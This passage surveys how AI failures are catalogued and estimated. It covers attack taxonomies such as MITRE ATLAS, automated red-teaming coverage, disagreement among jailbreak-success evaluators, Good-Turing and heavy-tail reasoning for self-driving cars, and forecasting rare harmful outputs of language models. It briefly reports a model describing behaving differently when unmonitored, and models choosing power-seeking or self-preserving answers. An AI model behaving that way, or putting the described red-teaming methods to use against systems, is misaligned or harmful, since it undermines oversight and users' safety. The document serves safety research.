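ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a list of techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE (2021) launched it with 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By May 2026 it had about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the list every month and has made it easier for outsiders to propose entries. Each technique has a maturity level. The lowest, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

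| Taxonomy | What an entry describes | Size | Updates | Evidence for an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Topic, usually a harm | 20 tags | None (single study) | Testers' transcripts |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Technique | 5,688 clusters | None (single study) | Excerpts from users' prompts |
| NIST | Type of attack, filed by goal | About two dozen | NIST plans one a year | Published research |
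| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | About 101 | Monthly | Research or a documented case, with a maturity level |

Two other widely used lists are much shorter. OWASP, a security foundation, publishes a list of the top ten risks to applications built on language models, which overlaps with the NIST and MITRE lists. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sorts the hazards in the December 2024 version of its safety benchmark into 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime or defamation. Because these categories describe harms, they are better suited to comparing models than to searching for causes.

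ATLAS has the best evidence for its entries, but many of them are not conditions in which a model misbehaves. MITRE took 14 of ATLAS's 16 groups of techniques from ATT&CK, its older list of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Stealing an employee's password may help an attacker reach an AI system, but it isn't an input to the model. The maturity level is also based on what has worked somewhere, so the developer of an agent still has to measure how often the technique works on that agent.

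### Testing category by category

Automated testers tend to find one attack that works and repeat it. A taxonomy can counteract this if the tester treats it as a grid and searches for attacks that fill the empty cells.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn this into an optimisation problem. Their software writes and revises prompts, and a detector scores each reply from 0 to 1 in six categories of misbehaviour, such as leaking data or misusing tools. The software looks for the set of prompts with the highest total score, subject to a limit of 1,000 prompts, a minimum level of variety and a minimum level of coverage:

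coverage = categories with at least one reply above the detection threshold / all categories

On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this method found 47 failures across all six categories. Without the coverage rule, it found 44 failures in only two categories.

However, coverage is easy to achieve. The researchers gave four other methods the same number of queries and counted the categories each one reached.

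| Method | Failures found | Categories with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Three human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Templates from public benchmarks | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 47 | 6 of 6 |

Three methods have full coverage, although one of them found more than twice as many failures as another. A category can also count as covered when the model has no weakness in it, because a single false alarm is enough. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 1,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false alarms. Wei and colleagues had experts confirm the failures they reported, but the formula does not require this.

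Like ErrorMap's categories, these six are failure modes and do not identify what triggered a failure. One is "deceptive alignment", which includes the example of a model that described behaving differently when nobody was monitoring it. Wei and colleagues are careful not to infer hidden intent from this.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, use a taxonomy that keeps causes and effects apart. They train a monitor that checks each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. Suppose an agent sends a medical record to a doctor who no longer treats the patient, because it relied on an old note in its memory. The monitor's training data would describe this on four axes:

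- The source of the unsafe pressure is stored memory (one of 8 categories).
- The fault, or the agent's mistake, is losing track of the current state (one of 10).
- The failure, or the rule broken, concerns the handling of information (one of 12).
- The harm is a loss of privacy (one of 10).

The source is the closest of the four to a triggering condition. A developer could plant an outdated note in an agent's memory and observe how the agent behaves.

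Existing recordings of agents contained few examples in some categories, so Gu and colleagues had language models write 512 new violations. Of these, 184 targeted the sparse categories and 328 targeted the monitor's errors. In the training data, the share of violations with a reporting fault (misstating or leaving out an important outcome) grew 7.9-fold, the share with a state-tracking fault grew 3.6-fold, the share in which the agent handled an incident unsafely grew 3.2-fold, and the share that started from stored memory grew 2.7-fold. The categories for environmental harm and flawed governing rules remained almost empty.

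These multiples reflect what the researchers asked for, so they don't show how often agents commit such violations in use. A language model also wrote each entire scenario, including the agent's actions, so the scenarios show that such a violation is conceivable, but not that an actual agent would commit it in those circumstances. Adding the scenarios to the training data still helped the monitor catch more violations while blocking less harmless work.

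### Coverage of what?

Gu and colleagues' four axes allow 9,600 combinations (8 × 10 × 12 × 10), so 512 new violations would cover only about 5% of them, even if each had a different combination. Full coverage isn't a sensible goal, because many combinations make no sense. But the same data can cover nearly every category and hardly any of the combinations, and the combination is often what matters, as with the pedestrian and the stop sign.

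Testers also measure their work against categories that they chose themselves or took from someone else. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. Those who reused a dataset rarely questioned its definitions of harm. One considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of an existing taxonomy, though that reasoning is only as sound as the taxonomy. Another had concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. A third pointed out that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions largely repeated the same actions in different words.

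Some gaps lie outside the categories. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 worked on single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. They would miss a condition that builds up over a long conversation, however many kinds of harm they covered. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, a teammate's earlier actions mattered a great deal, and a list of forbidden topics would not have led testers to them.

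Redrawing the categories can change a coverage score even if the tests and the computers stay the same. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK split its "Defense Evasion" category in two in April 2026. A company whose tests all fell into one of the new categories would have gone from covering the original category to missing one of its two replacements. One case study of 144 rules for detecting attacks, listed among MITRE's *Blog Posts*, found that matching the rules to ATT&CK entries does not show how deep or good the protection is.

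Red-teaming can find failures in every category of a taxonomy but find most of them in only a few. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an automated tester's successful prompts covered the range of harms in the WildTeaming data, but they were concentrated in medical and health topics when the tester ran in its more aggressive setting. Reporting the failure rate and the number of tests for each category would reveal this imbalance.

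Testers can look for missing categories by comparing their tests with what goes wrong in use. *STAR* (2024) placed red-team conversations on the same map as real conversations that users had flagged, and divided the map into 20 clusters. A cluster with many flagged conversations but no tests would be a gap that no category score could reveal. This comparison only works for a system already in use, and it misses problems that users don't notice.

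### Disagreement about what counts as success

Filling in a grid requires deciding whether the attack succeeded for each reply. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the software they used to judge the replies.

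To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators from these papers on identical replies. They used two types of attack on two of Meta's models, with 520 requests for each combination, for a total of 2,080 replies. One of the researchers also judged the 1,040 replies from one attack according to written rules. For that attack, the measured success rate against a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

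| Who judged the replies | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A paper using the HarmBench classifier could have presented Llama 3 as the safer model, while one using OpenAI Moderation could have presented it as the less safe one. The researcher's labels show no clear difference between the models. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It came largely from flagging Llama 3's refusals, a repeated error that significance tests don't detect.

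Evaluators disagree partly because they define harm differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and others count only text that could plausibly hurt someone. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. The success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one evaluator that scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, but counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

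The evaluator errors that harm a catalogue most are those that vary by topic. OpenAI Moderation flagged many refusals to requests about bombs and other weapons, and it has no category for misinformation. A developer who relied on it could conclude that weapons requests trigger hazardous behaviour and requests for fake news do not, when the evaluator had created the difference. The missing category may also affect the WildTeaming list, because WildTeaming used OpenAI's moderation tool to select conversations.

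Human judgements of success can also be unreliable. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, four raters reached a kappa of only 0.32 on a five-point scale of success, and 0.49 when they had to choose between success and failure. One person supplied the reference labels in Wan and colleagues' study, and that person may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country's history or geography is false. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the evaluator against a small labelled sample and consider reporting results from more than one evaluator. Stating the criterion would also help a catalogue, since the rate P(H|C) means little until someone has defined H.

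### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to such lists is that they are fixed, while attackers change their methods. Making a car safe in snow does not make fog more likely, but an attacker who finds one technique blocked will try another. Suppose a developer blocks every technique on its list, and those techniques account for 90% of past successful attacks. Successful attacks would fall by 90% if attackers kept using the same techniques, but would not fall at all if every attacker switched to an unlisted technique that worked equally well.

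Users' preferences for attack prompts shift quickly. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked the popularity of prompts during 2023 using votes on a website for sharing them, and treated the day a prompt received the most votes as the day it went viral. Prompts gained and lost popularity within the year, so a list from January would have described December's attacks poorly.

Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have generally done worse against testers who adapted their attacks to the defences. Wei and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, although the model they tested had no added defences. With the same number of queries, templates from public benchmarks triggered 18 failures and the adaptive search triggered 47.

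There are also usually several ways to get the same harmful answer. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared its method with an earlier one, PAIR, on the open model Vicuna. The two were about equally likely to find one successful attack for a given request (93% and 94%). The researchers then allowed 30 attempts per request and measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks. The average of these rates was 88% for WildTeaming and 60% for PAIR. A developer who tested with PAIR and blocked only what it found would have left many other attacks unblocked.

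This objection defeats the idea that a list of techniques could show that a system is secure, but lists have other uses. One is regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after every update to check that a problem they had solved has not come back. Cunningham and Dotter describe software for this kind of work, which replays attacks on an organisation's chatbot and lets the tester swap in a different model. An attacker's ability to invent new methods does not make it acceptable for the old ones to start working again. (Whether results carry over to later versions of a model is a separate matter.)

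Lists also give people a common vocabulary. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, it matched the patterns it found to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Defending against one of these techniques may also stop unlisted attacks that depend on it.

Many people who misuse a chatbot are not determined attackers. *JailbreaksOverTime* assumes that novices just want a prompt that works quickly, and a developer can block popular prompts while they stay popular. A few of the refund agent's customers might spend a week looking for a weakness, but probably far more would claim to be someone's wife and give up if the agent asked for proof.

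Security engineers keep such lists knowing that they are incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive. According to the October page of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI and restored an entry last seen in version 11. The maintainers evidently expect to have missed some techniques and sometimes to have removed entries too early.

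A developer who adds an attack technique to a catalogue of triggering conditions can record how often it succeeds, along with the date, the model version and the evaluator's criterion for success. The entry can also record how common the technique has been, as long as nobody treats that figure as a forecast.

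## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody has listed

The methods described so far can add entries to a catalogue, but none can show how much is still missing. The more often new hazardous events have causes that aren't in the catalogue, the more is probably missing. Statisticians can quantify this, provided that the events come from ordinary use. Conditions that experts thought of or testers searched for can't be used for this estimate, because they are not a random sample of what happens on the road.

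### The Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass is the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate it while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) calls their estimator arguably the most popular one for the missing mass. This estimator needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

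Suppose test cars drive for 10,000 hours and record 200 triggering events, in each of which some condition set off hazardous behaviour. The engineers sort the events by kind and find that 30 of them are the only one of their kind. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the 200 events at random and set it aside.
2. Check whether the other 199 include an event of the same kind. If they don't, the chosen event would have been new to anyone who had seen only those 199.
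3. This happens only if the chosen event is one of the 30, so the probability is 30/200, or 15%.
4. The 201st event should be about as likely to be new to someone who has seen 200.

In general, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of events. The cars had 0.02 triggering events an hour, so unseen kinds should cause about 0.003 an hour, or one every 333 hours. That is roughly the rate that would remain if the engineers perfectly repaired every condition they had seen.

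If another ten kinds had occurred exactly twice, the estimate's 95% margin of error would be about 0.0014 events an hour in either direction. The estimate covers only how often unseen kinds will occur, not how many there are, what they are or how much harm they would do.

### Independent events, a stable world and agreed kinds

The fourth step works only if the next event resembles a random draw from the same source as the first 200, which is not the case when events come in bursts. Suppose 50 of the 200 events happened in a single storm and were all of one kind, never seen outside it. Counting the storm as one event would raise the missing mass from 15% to about 21% (31 of 151), although the hourly rate would barely change. Bursts that have not happened yet are more worrying, because a single unseen condition could cause hundreds of events in one evening. Koopman warns that an incident such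 as a power outage could confuse many robotaxis at once.

The estimate also holds only if the system and the conditions it operates in stay the same. Ten thousand hours of summer driving provide no information about how the system drives in snow, and a software update can introduce new weaknesses.

The most awkward assumption is that people agree on what counts as a kind of event. In the table, 12 of the 30 one-off events involve vehicles with different overhanging loads, such as a ladder or a boat, and could be grouped as one kind. Ten other kinds occurred exactly twice, once by day and once at night, and could each be split into two.

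| How the engineers sort the same 200 events | Kinds seen once | Missing mass | Unseen events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 30 | 15% | 0.003 |
| Merge the 12 loads into "overhanging load" | 18 | 9% | 0.0018 |
| Split the ten kinds into day and night | 50 | 25% | 0.005 |
| Describe every event in full detail | 200 | 100% | 0.02 |

A team could get almost any answer by choosing its categories after seeing the data. A sensible rule is to settle the categories before counting, and to merge events only if one repair and one test would deal with all of them. Even then, two competent teams might disagree, as teams do when they sort the failures of software agents.

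The estimate can be useful even when testers have recorded no failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. The paper treats software testing like a biologist's search for species, and counts kinds of program behaviour instead of flaws. If any remaining flaw would show up as a new behaviour, the probability that the next input produces a new behaviour is an upper limit on the probability that it reveals a flaw. A carmaker could likewise count the kinds of situation its cars meet, whether or not anything goes wrong.

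*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the idea to machine learning. A single example of a situation is rarely enough to train or test a model, so the paper estimates the probability of encountering any situation that has fewer examples in the data than a minimum the developer chooses. This estimate could help a developer decide when a model should decline to answer.

### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman's main objection to relying on lists is that there may be too many rare conditions to find. Suppose triggering events occur 0.01 times an hour in two different worlds. In one, ten kinds of condition cause them all, and in the other, a thousand kinds do. A kind that occurs at rate r will appear at least once in T hours with probability

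1 − e^(−rT)

The table shows what engineers could expect after 10,000 hours of driving.

| | World with 10 kinds | World with 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind | 0.001 an hour | 0.00001 an hour |
| Events recorded | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Nearly always all 10 | About 95 |
| Rate after repairing every kind seen | Close to 0 | About 0.009 an hour |
| Good-Turing estimate of missing mass | Close to 0 | About 90% |

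In the world with 1,000 kinds, the engineers have a catalogue nearly ten times as long, but repairing everything in it removes less than 10% of the risk. They would need about 230,000 hours to find 90% of the kinds. The engineers can't tell which world they are in from the total number of events, which is the same in both. They can tell from the Good-Turing estimate, because almost every event in the world with 1,000 kinds is the only one of its kind.

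Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that has an unsafe surprise every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, engineers will see each about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they will see only 1% of them, and fixing those will increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

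In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) apply the argument directly to SOTIF. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might never be affordable, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

### Which world does driving resemble?

Koopman titled his 2018 slide on the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and data collected since then support part of his suspicion. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They predicted each vehicle's acceleration from its recent movements and measured the prediction errors. Errors of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common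 as a normal distribution (the bell curve) would imply. A power law, under which extreme values become rare much more slowly, predicted their frequency fairly well.

This shows that extreme manoeuvres are far more common than many traffic simulations assume, but not how many different conditions cause them. A heavy tail of hard braking could come from many causes or from a few very common ones, such as drivers following too closely.

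Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, noted that nobody had rigorously defined the "long-tail" problem, though people often discussed it. They argue that it arises because driving situations vary in very many ways and dangerous ones are so rare that most data contain little information about them. Koopman offers indirect evidence that the tail is heavy. After spending tens of billions of dollars, robotaxi companies still rely on remote human assistants for situations their cars can't handle, which he regards as an admission that they cannot catch every rare case. A company could test whether the tail is heavy for its own fleet by counting how many of its hazardous events are one of a kind.

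### Living with a heavy tail

One response is to narrow the operating domain. BMW's first Level 3 system, described in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, drives the car only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A restriction like this excludes unlisted conditions along with listed ones, so BMW does not have to anticipate everything that might happen at a village crossroads, where the system never operates. The drawback is that the system is useful only in traffic jams.

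Engineers can also design the car to notice unfamiliar situations and hand over to a person, which could work for conditions nobody has listed. Suppose a car recognises 80% of surprises and a remote assistant deals with 90% of those in time. The rate of hazardous events would fall by 72%, from 0.01 to 0.0028 an hour, in either world. In the world with 1,000 kinds, that is a far larger reduction than 10,000 hours of finding and fixing would achieve.

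The 80% may be hard to reach. Koopman points out that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations they have not been trained for. The assistant must understand the scene, which could take tens of seconds, and still have enough time and control to act. Assistants will also make mistakes. If one wrongly tells the car that a traffic light is green, the car cannot correct the error because it could not identify the colour itself.

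Engineers could also generalise from single surprises to whole classes, as the post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends. Suppose the 1,000 kinds fall into 50 classes of 20, such as "person in unusual clothing". Each class would produce about two events in 10,000 hours, so the engineers would see about 43 of the 50 classes. If repairing one member of a class repaired the rest, they could remove about 86% of the risk instead of less than 10%. This is the same step as merging kinds in the Good-Turing table, and it's valid only if the repair carries over to the rest of the class. For example, a network that has learned to recognise people in yellow raincoats may still miss someone in a dinosaur costume.

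Koopman and Wagner accept that some uncertainty will remain at release. They propose that developers release a car once practical testing and sound engineering give them reason to expect that it is safe, then investigate every incident and near miss in use. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so investigating them can reveal problems before people are hurt. But the public bears part of the risk while the developer is still finding these problems.

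### Limiting the total rate without naming conditions

Engineers can also put an upper limit on the total rate of hazardous events without identifying any of their causes. If events happen independently at rate r, the probability of having none over a distance T is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After driving T kilometres without an event, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T per kilometre. This result is known as the rule of three.

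ISO 21448 uses this reasoning in its annex on emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues give the formula as

τ = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate, α is the accepted probability of passing a system that is too dangerous, and τ is the distance the system must cover without an event. With α at 5% and a limit of one false braking in 2 million kilometres, the test distance is about 6 million kilometres.

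The distance is much longer for deaths. The research organisation RAND gives a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse would take about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about two and a half years to drive that far. According to the RAND abstract quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, some demonstrations of reliability would take hundreds of billions of miles.

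A car that is only as safe as the benchmark has a 5% chance of passing such a test, which requires it to cover the distance without an event. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to be about 28 times as safe as the benchmark. Engineers can plan a longer test that allows one event, which for deaths would mean about 435 million miles. But they have to decide this in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a test after an event would raise the probability of passing an unsafe system.

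The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings do not change during the test. Koopman (2025) objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the environment could invalidate the miles already driven, and that updates may come as often as weekly. He adds that the human benchmark varies greatly with circumstances.

A limit on the total rate covers both listed and unlisted conditions, but it does not show engineers what to repair. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* notes that ISO 21448 requires this kind of evidence in addition to an evaluation of known scenarios.

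### Shortening the test

Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the test distance. One uses the fact that most hazardous behaviour does no harm. Suppose another vehicle is following closely in one in ten false brakings, and its driver fails to stop in one in five of those cases. Then one false braking in 50 leads to a collision. If the acceptance criterion limits the rate of collisions, the permitted rate of false braking is 50 times that limit, and the test can be 50 times shorter.

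Another method, like the earlier calculation for the refund agent, multiplies how often a triggering condition occurs by how often the system fails when testers create that condition. If engineers have 97.5% confidence in each figure, they have at least 95% confidence in the product. The method can save a great deal of driving, but it works only for conditions that somebody has already listed. The failure probability may also change with the next version of the system, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting it.

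BMW's framework reduces the test driving needed by testing components separately. In its example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. If their errors are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many.

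An unlisted condition could make this estimate too low. If heavy snow blinds the camera and the lidar together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true probability of failure is about ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters would probably include no such snow. The calculation therefore reduces some of the uncertainty about unknown conditions by assuming that none of them affects two sensors at once.

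### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models can run far more tests than carmakers, but their models also receive far more inputs. If a model gives a million harmless answers in testing, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 3 in a million. At that rate, ten billion prompts could still produce up to 30,000 harmful answers.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt will lead to a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether one answer was harmful. A prompt with a probability of 1% will usually look as safe in a single test as one with a probability of one in a billion, even though it is much more likely to cause a failure.

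They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a simple pattern, in which every fixed increase in the value reduces the share of the data above it by the same factor. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so Jones and colleagues first convert each one into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, the pattern for the highest scores is a straight line:

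log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to prompts too rare to have appeared. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 prompts, and the rest come from the line.

| How rare the prompt is | Score ψ | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
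| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Among forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were that close.

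The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The average error was still a factor of about 50.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A model could output the same information in many other wordings. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the probability for the riskiest prompt would exceed 50%.

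The method also worked for behaviour that no user had requested. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as "be a health assistant", and measured how often they led a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%.

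### Measuring the risk of a single prompt

The forecast needs a probability for each test prompt, and estimating a small one by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

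estimate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce it. If the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the model's internal values, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

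Checking only one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model would comply with. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack. This makes it hard to define kinds of condition for a language model, because two prompts that anyone would put in the same category can differ in risk by a factor of millions.

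Angell and colleagues then accurately predicted the highest risk among 70% of the reworded requests from the estimates for the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, and the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller. This is a much easier test than using a thousand prompts to forecast the highest risk among a billion.

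### When the sample lacks a rare kind of prompt

Forecasts were less accurate on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

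Schwarzer and Niekum break the error down by cause. Random variation in the few highest scores tends to make forecasts slightly too high. The true pattern may also be a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. But if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use, the forecast will tend to be too low, because the line describes only the kinds that were present. This heavy-tail problem may also explain why the method did better in the original study. There, a language model had generated all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, so they were probably less varied than real prompts.

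One proposed remedy is to train the model to be easier to forecast. The training repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusts the model to make the forecast from the test to the deployment more accurate. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts.

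Such training can raise the risk if forecast accuracy is its only goal. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of prompt that nobody has collected.

### Estimating very small probabilities directly

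Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took on the harder task of estimating the probability that a random input makes a model produce a particular word or word fragment. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would rarely have produced the output. They checked the estimates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which was feasible because the models were tiny.

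Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects the estimate to account for the search. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often those values would reach the range that produces the output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it could work even when nobody can find a triggering input, as is the case with an unlisted condition.

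In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches for the rarest outputs often fail and return an estimate of zero. Their alternative works through the model's internal values in stages. For example, it breaks a probability of one in 100 million into eight steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure. This method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, an older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team might prefer that error, though it would then investigate some risks that turn out to be negligible.

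Both studies used models with at most four layers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tests models closer to current systems, using a method that needs no access to a model's internal values. Applied to ten open models and two frontier models, the method found prompts that made the model consume excessive computing resources and estimated how often this would happen under a chosen mix of prompts. The estimates depend on that mix, which will go out of date as users share new attack prompts. The paper also notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use become uninformative when a behaviour is rare enough.

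## Whether a listed condition holds for new data and other models

The refund agent's developers have linked gift returns to wrong payments, using different failures from the ones that first suggested the link. They might now expect the same result at a sister shop abroad, with another company's model, or after the next update of their own model. Any one of these expectations could be wrong even if the others are right.

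| Gift returns make wrong payments more likely... | Confirmed by | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|
| in new requests to the same shop | A high lift in requests that nobody used to find the condition | A lift near 1 in a sample large enough to show the original effect |
| in another shop | A high lift in that shop's own requests | A lift near 1 there, while it stays high in the first shop |
| with another model | More wrong payments on gift requests than on otherwise identical ones | The same failure rate on both |
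| in the next version of the model | More wrong payments on gift requests, with both versions tested side by side | No difference in the new version, while the old one still shows it |

A condition can also raise the failure rate in both the original setting and a new one, but by different amounts. Suppose gift returns fail 3% of the time in the first shop and 0.6% in the second, while other requests fail about 0.17% of the time in both. The lift falls from about 17 to 3.5. The second shop's testers can still use the entry to decide where to look, but anyone who used the 3% to calculate that shop's risk would overestimate it by a factor of five.

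### New data from the same source

The failure rate is usually lower in new data than in the original search, because the search tends to select groups whose samples happened to contain many failures. A lower rate therefore doesn't refute a condition, and neither does a small sample without failures. If the system really makes a wrong payment on 3% of gift returns, a sample of 100 gift returns has about a 1 in 20 chance of containing no wrong payments. With 300 gift returns, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

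Bad labels can also produce a false pattern, and more data labelled in the same way will reproduce it. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) gives an example from software that generates school test questions. A keyword rule sorted 3,556 failed questions by what was wrong with them, and three patterns seemed to link a type of problem to a question format. An independent model then relabelled 450 of the failures from the same written feedback.

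Only one pattern held under both labelling methods. The wrong level of difficulty accounted for about 36% of failures in fill-in-the-gap questions under each method, compared with 17% and 13% in multiple-choice questions. The keyword rule also attributed 17% to 22% of failures to phonetics and reference skills, but the independent model attributed at most 2% to them. The rule assigned a category whenever the feedback mentioned one of that category's words, and the researchers withdrew a conclusion they had based on the rule.

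This check reused the old failures, so it can't show that the surviving pattern would appear in newly generated questions. A stricter test would use both new inputs and a new way of recognising the condition.

### Another city, hospital or language

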